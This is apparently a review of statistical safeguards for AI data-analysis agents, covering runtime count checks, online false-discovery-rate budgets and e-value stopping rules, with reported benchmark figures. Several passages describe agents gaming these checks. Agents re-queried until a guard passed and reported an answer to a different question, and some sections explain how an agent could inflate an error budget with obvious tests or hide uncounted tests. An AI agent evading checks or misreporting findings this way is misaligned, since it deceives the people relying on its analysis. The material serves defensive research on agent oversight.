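RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on the easy DABStep tasks, getting 80.6% correct compared with 86.1%. The gap is only four tasks out of 72, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, one possible cause is that RADAR rejected sound steps. On the 378 hard tasks, RADAR more than doubled the share of correct answers, from 22.8% to 47.1%.

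### Warn the agent or withhold the number?

A runtime that detects a problem can warn the agent or block it from using the result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares these two responses. An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. If an agent gets a filter's name slightly wrong, some APIs ignore the filter and return a count of everything, with no error. Dip and colleagues found this or a similar silent failure in 11 of 15 public research APIs. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

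A single wrong count looks like any other number, so the SilentGuard system sends extra queries to test it. Suppose a catalogue has 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 60 did not. The counts for these two groups must add up to the count of all tumour samples. If the API ignores the quality filter, it returns 150 for each group, and the total is 300 instead of 150. SilentGuard repeats this test for every condition in the request.

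If a count fails, SilentGuard sends the request again. If the new count also fails, SilentGuard removes the number from the response before the agent sees it. It then accepts only an answer from a count that passed. After rejecting two unverified answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

The main experiment ran seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, on 36 counting questions about 400 artificial records. In the runs with a fault, the API made the same kind of mistake on every call. In some conditions, a separate language model judged each result. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault, and "withheld" means the answer gave no count.

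| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | Withheld | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Judge advises, without the extra queries | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Judge advises, with the extra queries | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge blocks, without the extra queries | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Judge blocks, with the extra queries | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
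| Warning from the count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may decline to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Blocking had almost no effect when the judge lacked the extra queries, because the judge had no evidence that a count was wrong. The extra queries also had almost no effect when the judge could not block, since the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged. That judge had flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs.

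Telling agents that they could decline to answer made the warning much more effective, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Among newer models given a plain warning, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 11.3% wrong answers, GPT-5.6 Terra 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna 63.2%. The warning also lowered Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. SilentGuard kept wrong answers at or below 1.4% for all three models without lowering their accuracy on fault-free tasks.

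With SilentGuard, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, so it prevented errors mainly by giving no answer. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the API mishandled only conditions containing "not". In these cases, the count the agent requested was right, but SilentGuard's own test queries failed, so it withheld the count.

How much this matters depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of the API's responses were faulty, agents without a guard would answer 90% of the questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of the questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

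Missing values would cause another kind of false alarm. If five of the 150 tumour samples had no quality result, the API might correctly count 90 that passed and 55 that did not. These add up to 145, not 150, so SilentGuard would withhold the correct count of 90. This problem did not arise in the artificial catalogue, but many real tables have missing values, and the check would need a third query to count them.

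The experiment also provides little evidence about most statistical work, because its main tasks were counts. A similar sum works for totals, such as revenue, but not for averages or p-values. In a smaller test, agents had to list the matching records under faults that Dip and colleagues had not designed the system to handle. Wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

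### Refusals that an agent can act on

Blocking can lead to more correct answers when the agent can fix the problem. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, so that the agents used filter names the APIs would ignore. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a simple rule that rejects any filter name missing from the API's published list. On most of the APIs, the rejection also gave the agent the allowed names, much as RADAR returns the values in a column.

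An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying to get past the check. Dip and colleagues tested a version that accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. This version gave 8.8% wrong answers, about half of them from agents that kept sending new queries until one passed, then reported its count even though it answered a different question. When SilentGuard removed the number, 1.7% of answers were wrong. An agent that calls Roth's "split" function again to get fresh test rows would get around a guard in a similar way.

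Automatic repair has a different risk, which is that it can label a wrong count as verified. A version that recalculated suspect counts by another method got 57.3% right and only 3.0% wrong on the faults it was built for. Dip and colleagues then ran it on 216 cases with new types of fault. It returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it had labelled 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. On the same cases, SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, and withheld the rest. All 53 came from faults that its check could not detect.

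A runtime can also be too strict about repeated violations. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on tasks with rules about which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. In one setting, the runtime blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models followed the rules better than with no enforcement, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, was the worst of the three for four of the models because they had no chance to recover.

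The agents in Elkoussy and Perez's experiment could override a block by repeating the call, but they rarely did. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, most agents reported a number that a judge had flagged. Requiring an agent to repeat a blocked call may therefore work better than attaching a warning to a number it already has. However, the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this, since Elkoussy and Perez used artificial arithmetic tools and rules about procedure, not errors in data.

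## How can an agent test many hypotheses and limit false findings?

A runtime can check every query an agent writes and still let false findings through, because even sound tests produce some false positives. Suppose an agent tests 20 explanations for why customers cancel, each at the 5% level. Four are right, and each test has 80% power to detect a real effect. On average, the agent will report 3.2 real effects and 0.8 false ones, so about one finding in five will be false. If only one explanation is right, more than half of the findings will be false.

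The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the analysis. If a repetition reports R findings and V of them are false, its share is V/R, or zero if it reports no findings. The FDR is about 17% for the agent with four right explanations. The marginal FDR is the share of false findings after pooling the findings from all the repetitions, which is 20% here.

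The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which needs all the p-values at once. For 20 tests and a 5% target, the software sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

A correction that depends on the total number of tests doesn't suit an agent that chooses each hypothesis after seeing the last result. Suppose its first test gives p = 0.04, which counts as a finding if there is only one test. If the second test gives p = 0.5, the first p-value now has to be below 0.025, so the agent must withdraw the finding. By then it may have designed several more tests around it. Online procedures avoid this by setting each threshold before the test, using only past results,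 and never revising a decision. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, give language-model agents as one reason for developing online procedures.

### LORD as a budget

Sargsyan's system uses an online procedure called LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari developed. LORD starts with a small error budget, uses part of it on each test, and adds to it after each finding. The threshold for test number t is

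α(t) = γ(t) × W + (α − W) × Σ γ(t − s)

Here α is the target FDR and W is the initial budget, or wealth. The sum covers every earlier test s that produced a finding. The shares γ(1), γ(2) and so on are fixed and add up to 1 over an infinite sequence of tests. The first five are 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0070.

In Sargsyan's example, an agent tries five changes to a classifier, with α = 0.05 and W = 0.005. The p-values are invented.

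| Test | Change | p-value | Threshold | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RBF kernel (curved class boundaries) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Feature scaling | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Different regularization strength | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Feature selection | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The first test produces a finding, so the second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or 0.00247. Feature scaling, with a p-value of 0.048, would have passed at the 5% level but fails this one. The third threshold drops to 0.00057 because the finding came two tests earlier, which reduces its share from 0.0535 to 0.0116.

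The budget limits false findings because a valid test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive with a probability no higher than its threshold. The expected number of false findings is therefore no more than the expected sum of the thresholds. With R findings, the thresholds can't add up to more than W + (α − W) × R, which is at most 0.05 × R once there is a finding. This keeps the marginal FDR at or below 5%.

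The order of the tests also affects the result. If the agent had tried feature scaling first, the threshold for the RBF kernel would have been 0.00006, and the kernel's p-value of 0.00009 would have missed it. An agent should therefore test its most promising hypotheses first, using separate data to decide which those are. If it has had no findings by its hundredth test, the threshold is about 0.000002.

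LORD is also a poor choice for short runs. The first five shares add up to only 0.09, so most of the initial budget is reserved for tests that an agent that runs only five tests will never reach. If the team knows in advance that there will be five tests, dividing 0.05 by five (the Bonferroni correction) gives each test a threshold of 0.01, which is more lenient than every threshold in the table.

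### A test the agent can't leave out of the count

A software library that calculates LORD thresholds doesn't help if the agent forgets to call it or compares the p-value with 0.05 anyway. Sargsyan puts the test and the accounting into one function, `testHypothesis`, which works as follows:

1. It reads the current state, which includes the number of tests so far and which of them produced findings.
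2. It runs the experiment through the scaffold and receives a p-value.
3. It calculates the threshold, makes the decision and updates the state.
4. It checks that the test count has gone up by exactly one, and stops the program if it hasn't.

The function is written in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about how data can pass between operations. Those rules prevent a program from running a test through the function without updating the budget. A language model could still calculate another p-value elsewhere and mention it in a report, so the report should take its findings only from the function's record.

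The FDR guarantee depends on four conditions, and the support for them varies.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each threshold depends only on past results | Enforced by construction | The threshold calculation receives only the past state |
| Each p-value is independent of earlier decisions | Enforced by construction | Each hypothesis has its own validation rows |
| The thresholds stay within the budget | Proved | Machine-checked proofs for exact and for rounded arithmetic |
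| The p-values are valid when there is no effect | Assumed | A simulation of the chosen test |

Sargsyan wrote the proofs for exact arithmetic in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They show that LORD, as the system runs it, controls the marginal FDR. For the ordinary FDR, they cover only thresholds that don't depend on earlier findings, so the full procedure still relies on Javanmard and Montanari's published proof. The proof for rounded arithmetic needs a safety margin, which Sargsyan's settings exceed at least eightfold. Without the margin, rounding could push a threshold over the budget, but in Sargsyan's example the excess is about 0.00000000000000006, far too little to affect an analysis. Invalid p-values are a much greater practical risk than rounding, and the validity of p-values is the one condition that the system only assumes.

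### The cost in missed effects

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them real effects, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The first two rows below give the simulation results, and the last two come from a rough calculation for the same p-value distributions.

| Method | FDR | Power | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test at 5% | 41% | 64% | 128 |
| LORD | 1.1% | 29% | 58 |
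| Benjamini-Hochberg | about 4.5% | about 40% | about 79 |
| Bonferroni | about 0.1% | about 20% | about 41 |

Without correction, the agent reports about 90 false findings and 128 real ones. With LORD, it reports fewer than one false finding on average but misses 142 of the 200 real effects. LORD keeps the FDR well below the 5% target partly because it reserves much of the budget for later tests. Even after 10,000 tests, the shares add up to only 0.38.

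In the simulation, applying Benjamini-Hochberg after all the tests are done would find about 21 more real effects than LORD. An agent that doesn't need to act on each result immediately should probably wait, as long as it counts every test. The simulation used valid, independent p-values, so it tested the correction methods and not an agent's ability to produce such p-values.

### Three findings that the budget couldn't stop

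The first version of Sargsyan's system compared models with a cross-validated t-test that treated the results of 30 overlapping folds as independent. In a case study on the wine dataset, three of five changes gave p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's thresholds. So even with a correct error budget, changes counted as findings on badly exaggerated evidence.

The scaffold replaces the t-test with a permutation test on held-out rows. It takes the difference between the two models' errors on each row and flips its sign at random, rather than shuffling group labels, because either sign is equally likely if the models are equally good. In 4,000 trials with no real difference between the models, the permutation test had a false positive rate of 0.049, compared with 0.37 for the t-test.

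With the permutation test, none of the five changes passed. The smallest p-value was 0.125, for feature selection. But Sargsyan notes that feature scaling does help on this dataset, so the valid procedure missed at least one real improvement. The study's second threshold was 0.00029, and this kind of test on n rows can't give a p-value below 1/2^n. To meet it, feature scaling would have needed at least 12 rows on which the models differed, all in its favour, which is hard to get when five hypotheses share the validation rows of a small dataset.

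Sargsyan repeated the study on an artificial dataset of 6,000 points, using about 720 of them to validate each of five hypotheses. The system found all three real improvements, with p-values of 0.0008 or less, and rejected both changes that made no difference. This shows that the procedure can detect effects when there is enough data. However, it was a single demonstration with large effects, and validation used about 3,600 of the points.

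### Methods that waste less or assume less

LORD deducts from the budget for every test, including tests of real effects, which can't produce false positives. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) reduces this waste by estimating how much of the budget went to true null hypotheses. By default, it deducts nothing for a p-value of 0.5 or below and twice the test's threshold for a p-value above that. When the null hypothesis is true, each case happens about half the time, so the average deduction equals the threshold. Real effects rarely give p-values above 0.5, so they use little of the budget.

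For example, suppose an agent has run ten tests with a threshold of 0.01 each and has two findings. LORD adds up the thresholds to get 0.10 and estimates that up to 5% of the findings are false. If only two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, SAFFRON gets 0.04 and estimates 2%, which leaves room for more lenient thresholds later. But SAFFRON starts with thresholds half as high for the same initial budget and shares. It helps most when real effects are common and strong, and it may not help an agent that mostly tests bad ideas.

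*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses both online and batch correction. Its pipeline looks for differences in behaviour between a language model and a modified version of it. GPT-5 proposes a difference after reading 20 pairs of responses. Another language model then scores held-out responses without being told which version wrote them, and a Mann-Whitney test compares the two versions' scores.

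Pope and colleagues use SAFFRON during the run to decide which hypotheses enter a running summary, which steers GPT-5 towards themes it hasn't covered. For the final report, they apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all the p-values. This division is sensible because a false entry in the summary only slightly misdirects the search, and the reported findings benefit from the more powerful batch method.

LORD and SAFFRON need independent p-values for their full FDR guarantees. The p-values are not independent if, for instance, an agent compares 20 treatments with the same control group. If the control patients happen to do badly, all 20 treatments will look better than they are. Methods based on e-values, another measure of evidence, can control the FDR even when the tests depend on one another in unknown ways. *e-GAI* (2025) introduces e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON.

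This protection can greatly reduce power. Where a p-value method requires p to be at most 0.01, an e-value method requires an e-value of at least 100. One standard conversion turns a p-value into the e-value 1/(2√p), which reaches 100 only when p is 0.000025 or less. E-values built directly from the data can lose less power. *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) recovers some of the lost power by returning some or all of the budget a test used when its e-value exceeds the threshold. In its version of one such method, with a threshold of 100, an e-value of 100.5 returns half of that budget and an e-value of 101 returns all of it.

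Agents may also choose when to stop testing based on the results, such as just after a finding. Sargsyan's proofs cover any number of tests fixed in advance, but not a number chosen this way. Xu and colleagues study a stricter measure, the expected value of the highest share of findings that are false at any point in the run. A method that keeps this below 5% also keeps the expected false share below 5% whenever the agent stops. One e-value method, e-LOND, does this under any dependence between tests, and Xu and colleagues' improved versions find more effects with the same guarantee.

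### Reused data and unreported tests

Methods that tolerate dependence between p-values do not make it safe for an agent to choose hypotheses from the data it tests them on. If an agent fixes 20 hypotheses in advance and tests them all on one dataset, each p-value can be valid on its own, and a dependence-tolerant method can correct for the number of tests. But if the agent notices in the dataset that customers in Leeds cancel unusually often, and then tests that on the same rows, the p-value is already too small, and no correction that assumes it is valid can repair it.

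An agent can easily test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes HypAgent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, it proposes six directions, screens them against the data, and refines a promising one into a claim. The published algorithm passes the same dataset to both the screening and validation steps. Unless the validation step sets rows aside, an ordinary p-value from it would not account for the screening.

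In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) studied searches in which a language model scores about 100 trading strategies on the same historical prices. The system accepts a strategy only if its score beats a bar, set at an estimate of the best score that luck alone would produce. The bar depends on the number of strategies tried and the spread of their scores. Of 37 searches with the bar, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later data, no group of searches showed a return clearly different from zero.

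The bar therefore prevented many unsupported claims, but the study can't show how often it would reject a strategy that works. Gençay doesn't claim to control the false discovery rate, because the trials are too dependent on one another. A hundred strategies were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones, so counting them as 100 could make the bar too strict.

An agent could also lower this bar by adding mediocre strategies. Each one raises the bar slightly by increasing the count, but lowers it more by narrowing the spread of scores. By Gençay's formula, adding 50 strategies with exactly average scores to an initial 50 would lower the bar by about 22%. Gençay counters this by setting a minimum spread in advance or by never letting the bar fall.

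LORD has a different loophole, since every finding adds to the budget. An agent could test obvious facts, such as whether shops sell more in December, and use the added budget to test speculative hypotheses. The results could meet a 5% overall FDR target even if they consisted of 95 obvious findings and five surprising ones that were all false. A team can prevent this by keeping a separate budget for the hypotheses it cares about and excluding known facts from it.

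All these methods fail if the agent runs tests that nobody counts. Suppose it tests 1,000 false hypotheses on the validation rows and submits only the one with the smallest p-value to LORD, as its first test. That p-value has almost a one in four chance of falling below the 0.00027 threshold. Sargsyan's function would calculate everything correctly but record only one test. The validation data therefore has to be kept where the agent can't access it, as in Sargsyan's isolated environment.

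Asking agents to keep their own records is less reliable. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gave agents tools for registering hypotheses and attaching evidence to them. GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis in three runs, but GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses open. In one of three runs, the much older GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. A multiple-testing correction based on those records would have left out that work.

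The cleanest way to limit false findings is to test each hypothesis on rows that were not used to choose it, but this quickly uses up a fixed dataset. Splitting a study of 64 people per group among five hypotheses leaves about 13 per group for each, which cuts the power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation from 80% to less than 25%. At the first significance threshold in Sargsyan's case studies, 0.0013, the power with 13 people per group would be about 2%. A reusable holdout adds noise to query results so that an agent can query the same rows repeatedly.

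When new data keeps arriving, the agent doesn't have to divide a fixed supply of data. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a team can add or drop treatments at any time, for example when a generative model proposes a new advertisement. The team can base the decision to add a treatment on everything seen so far, because the treatment's test uses only people who enter the experiment while it is running. An agent analysing a finished spreadsheet can't collect more people, so it may have to present its later ideas as hypotheses for another study.

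## Can an agent stop testing whenever the evidence looks strong enough?

Even with a single hypothesis, an agent can produce a false finding if it keeps checking the p-value and stops as soon as the result looks significant. Suppose it tests whether a new web page sells more than the old one, and recalculates the p-value at regular intervals as customers arrive. If the two pages sell equally well, each p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, but the chance that at least one does is higher.

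| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The chance of a false positive rises more slowly than it would for separate tests, because successive looks share most of their data. But it keeps rising, so an agent that could wait forever would eventually get a significant result even if the pages were identical.

If the team knows the number of looks in advance, it can use a stricter p-value threshold at each one. For five looks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall type I error rate at 5%. An agent that decides when to stop as it goes needs an anytime-valid test, which controls the type I error rate no matter how the agent uses the data so far to make that decision.

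### From e-values to a stopping rule

Anytime-valid tests often use e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, use e-values for drug trials that a developer can extend in stages. The null hypothesis is that the drug's success rate is below a baseline θ. If X of the n patients in a stage recover, the e-value for that stage is

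exp(X) / (1 + 1.718 × θ)^n

Suppose the baseline is 50% and the regulator accepts a 10% risk of approving a drug that falls short of it. In the first stage, 8 of 10 patients recover, which gives an e-value of 6.0. The developer then runs a second stage, in which 7 of 10 recover, for an e-value of 2.2. The product of the two e-values is 13.4. The regulator approves the drug because the product has reached 1/0.1, or 10.

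This rule follows from three steps:

1. The second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened in the first stage, if the drug is no better than the baseline. The expected product is therefore also at most 1. In betting terms, the developer has staked the first payout on a second bet that is no better than fair.
2. Choosing when to stop doesn't help, because no rule for leaving such a game makes it profitable on average. The expected product is still at most 1 when the developer stops.
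3. If the product reached 10 more than 10% of the time, its average would be above 1. So under the null hypothesis it reaches 10 at most 10% of the time.

An agent that rejects the null hypothesis when the product of its e-values reaches 1/α has a type I error rate of at most α. This guarantee requires each e-value to be valid given everything that came before it, so the agent must choose each test before it sees the data for that test.

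Being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power. An ordinary one-sided test on the first ten patients gives p = 0.055, which would already have been significant at the 10% level if the developer had planned only one stage.

### POPPER and the ZAP70 example

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this rule. A user gives it a broad hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein in the immune system. One test on existing data is unlikely to settle such a claim, so POPPER tests several of its measurable consequences, or sub-hypotheses:

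1. A design agent receives the hypothesis, descriptions of the data tables, and the earlier tests with their p-values. It proposes a sub-hypothesis and a way to test it, then criticizes and revises its own proposal.
2. A relevance checker, which is another language-model prompt, scores how strongly the test bears on the main hypothesis. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose something else.
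3. An execution agent writes and runs Python code on the data and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running product. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER stops and counts the hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

The design agent sees only metadata, such as the names of tables and columns, so it can't choose a test based on whether the data happen to favour it. The published prompt also mentions example rows, but a row or two should reveal very little about a correlation.

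The formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The ZAP70 figures correspond to κ = 0.5, which gives 0.5/√p, the standard conversion mentioned earlier. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is 1. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, and a larger p-value gives an e-value below 1, which counts against the research hypothesis. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the product of the e-values has to reach 1/α, or 10. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach that threshold.

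| Round | What the test looks for | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interaction between ZAP70 and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and the pathway | Test failed | 0.5 (implied) | 1.33 (implied) |
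| 4 | Link between rare ZAP70 variants and related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final product of 30.78 is possible only if the failed test halved the evidence. Leaving that test out would give about 61.5. Yet Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed attempt and moves on, and their published algorithm leaves failed tests out of the calculation. The hypothesis passes either way, but the difference could change the outcome of other runs.

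If an agent reported a failure whenever the p-value exceeded 0.25, ignoring those tests would replace e-values below 1 with 1. Under the null hypothesis, the average factor per round would rise from 1 to 1.25. Over five rounds the expected product could reach 3.05, so the guaranteed limit on false positives would rise from 10% to about 30%. Halving the accumulated evidence after each failure is safe, because 0.5 is the lowest e-value this conversion can give. In a footnote to the published version, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring failures can make the e-value invalid, but say they saw few problems of this kind.

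### Error rates on three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 DiscoveryBench hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of gene hypotheses called TargetVal, one about interleukin-2 (IL-2) and the other about interferon-gamma (IFN-γ), both immune proteins. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, and the figures are averages over five runs.

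| False positives (target: 10%) | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | IFN-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's combined test instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| ReAct agent alone | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

| Power | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | IFN-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
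| Fisher's combined test instead of e-values | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| ReAct agent alone | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The relevance checker made a large difference on the gene hypotheses. Without it, POPPER found more real effects but also validated about a third of the false hypotheses. An ordinary ReAct agent made few false claims but found almost none of the real gene effects.

Fisher's combined test merges several independent p-values into one. It assumes a fixed number of tests, so checking the combined p-value after every test raises the false positive rate. Even with valid, independent p-values, checking this way at a 10% threshold would give about 18% false positives with up to three tests and 22% with up to five. If this version of POPPER checked after every test, as the standard one does, repeated checking could explain much of its error, though its error rate on DiscoveryBench is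 too high for that to be the only cause.

In another variation, a language model estimated the strength of the evidence directly instead of converting a p-value. Its false-positive rate ranged from 1.6% on IL-2 to 18.0% on IFN-γ, so the model's estimates were a poor substitute for the formula.

Huang and colleagues count a method's error as controlled if the 10% target lies within one standard deviation of its average. A method that averaged 15% could therefore pass if its results varied enough between runs, for example with a standard deviation of 6 points. They also mark a baseline called Self-Refine as a failure, although its false positive rate on DiscoveryBench, 11.7% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, meets the criterion. Counting it as a pass wouldn't change the ranking, since Self-Refine had less power than POPPER.

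A bigger concern is that POPPER's error rates are much higher than valid p-values would produce. If the p-values were valid and independent, the product of the e-values would reach 10 in only about 1% of cases with up to three tests, and just under 2% with up to five. On DiscoveryBench, that would mean about one false positive among 86 false hypotheses, but POPPER averaged about nine. Some of its tests must therefore have violated the guarantee's conditions. POPPER still came close to its target because the conversion from p-values to e-values is strict enough to offset most of the errors. This margin may not be large enough for another model or dataset.

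### Weaker models and human experts

Results for other models, all since superseded, show how easily the margin can run out.

| Model | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, IL-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 9.6% | 73.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
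| o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65.4% | 33.6% |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones, so validation was little evidence that a hypothesis was true. POPPER used the same formula and threshold with the other models. Huang and colleagues call the error control of Llama and GPT-4o reasonable, although both miss the one-standard-deviation criterion on DiscoveryBench.

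*POPPER*, a set of slides by Jin (2025), gives the results of a comparison between the POPPER system and nine computational biologists, who each received two IL-2 hypotheses and the same data. Half of the 18 hypotheses were true. POPPER found six of the nine true hypotheses, and so did the experts as a group. One side wrongly accepted one of the nine false hypotheses, and the other accepted two. POPPER was 9.7 times faster than the experts and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

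With so few hypotheses, the comparison can't show that the two are equally reliable. One false positive in nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 50%. Two of the nine participants also described themselves as beginners in statistical testing.

### Does each test follow from the hypothesis?

The guarantee holds only if every test's null hypothesis is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. In one of Huang and colleagues' published runs, POPPER used o1 to test the claim that the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2. Its first test looked for a correlation between the activity of the two genes across tissues. But two genes that are both active in immune cells will tend to correlate whether or not one regulates the other. The test could therefore give strong evidence of a correlation even if GRAP2 had no effect on IL-2.

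The relevance checker gave this test 0.8 out of 1, while noting that correlation doesn't prove causation. It is instructed to rate how relevant and informative a test is, not whether the test's null hypothesis must hold when the main null hypothesis does. The design agent is prompted to consider that condition, so meeting it depends mainly on the agent's criticism of its own proposal. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposals on the checker's scale and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker.

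The benchmarks may understate this problem. Shuffling a column breaks its correlations with the other columns, including those that come from a shared cause. A misleading correlation between two immune genes would therefore tend to disappear from the shuffled data but remain in a real analysis. A harder test would use unshuffled data and genes that showed no effect on IL-2 in a laboratory screen.

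### Is each p-value valid given the earlier ones?

Each p-value also has to be valid given the data that the agent has already used. Jin lists "Data is not reused" among the ways to meet this condition. In the GRAP2 run, however, the first three completed tests all used the same table of gene activity:

| Test | p-value | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 across tissues | 0.031 | 2.8 |
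| Whether the two genes are active in the same tissues | 0.183 | 3.3 |
| The same correlation, adjusted for general gene activity | 0.028 | 9.9 |

The products here come from applying 0.5/√p to the published p-values. The third test largely repeats the first, yet it triples the product, bringing it almost to the threshold. The design agent then proposed a fourth test of the same correlation on the same table. The hypothesis was true in this case, but reusing data would also make a chance correlation look stronger than it is.

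The limit on the number of tests gives some protection. If an agent repeated the same test five times, the product would reach 10 whenever the p-value was below about 0.1, so the false-positive rate would be about 10%. With ten repeats, it would be about 16%. Reused data could therefore explain part of the gap between POPPER's measured error rates and the 1% or 2% expected from valid, independent tests.

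Hiding the data from the design agent also doesn't help if its model was trained on that data. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model could predict which tests will be significant, yet their own gene tables come from well-known public sources.

The execution agent can also get the p-value wrong. In a false positive on the IL-2 benchmark, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A are linked to immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell, which had little to do with IL-2, and turned that result into a very small p-value.

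Huang and colleagues used o1 to sort 128 failed runs by cause, and checked 30 of its labels by hand. The most common cause was misreading p-values (35.9%), such as accepting an invalid p-value or drawing the wrong conclusion from a valid one. Ineffective tests accounted for 28.1%, and tests that didn't follow from the main hypothesis for 17.2%. These are shares of failed runs, which include missed effects as well as false positives, so they don't show how often POPPER's p-values are invalid overall.

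### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of POPPER with newer models, though related ideas have appeared in later work on other problems. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to systems that check an agent's work, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit false findings across many behaviours of an AI model.

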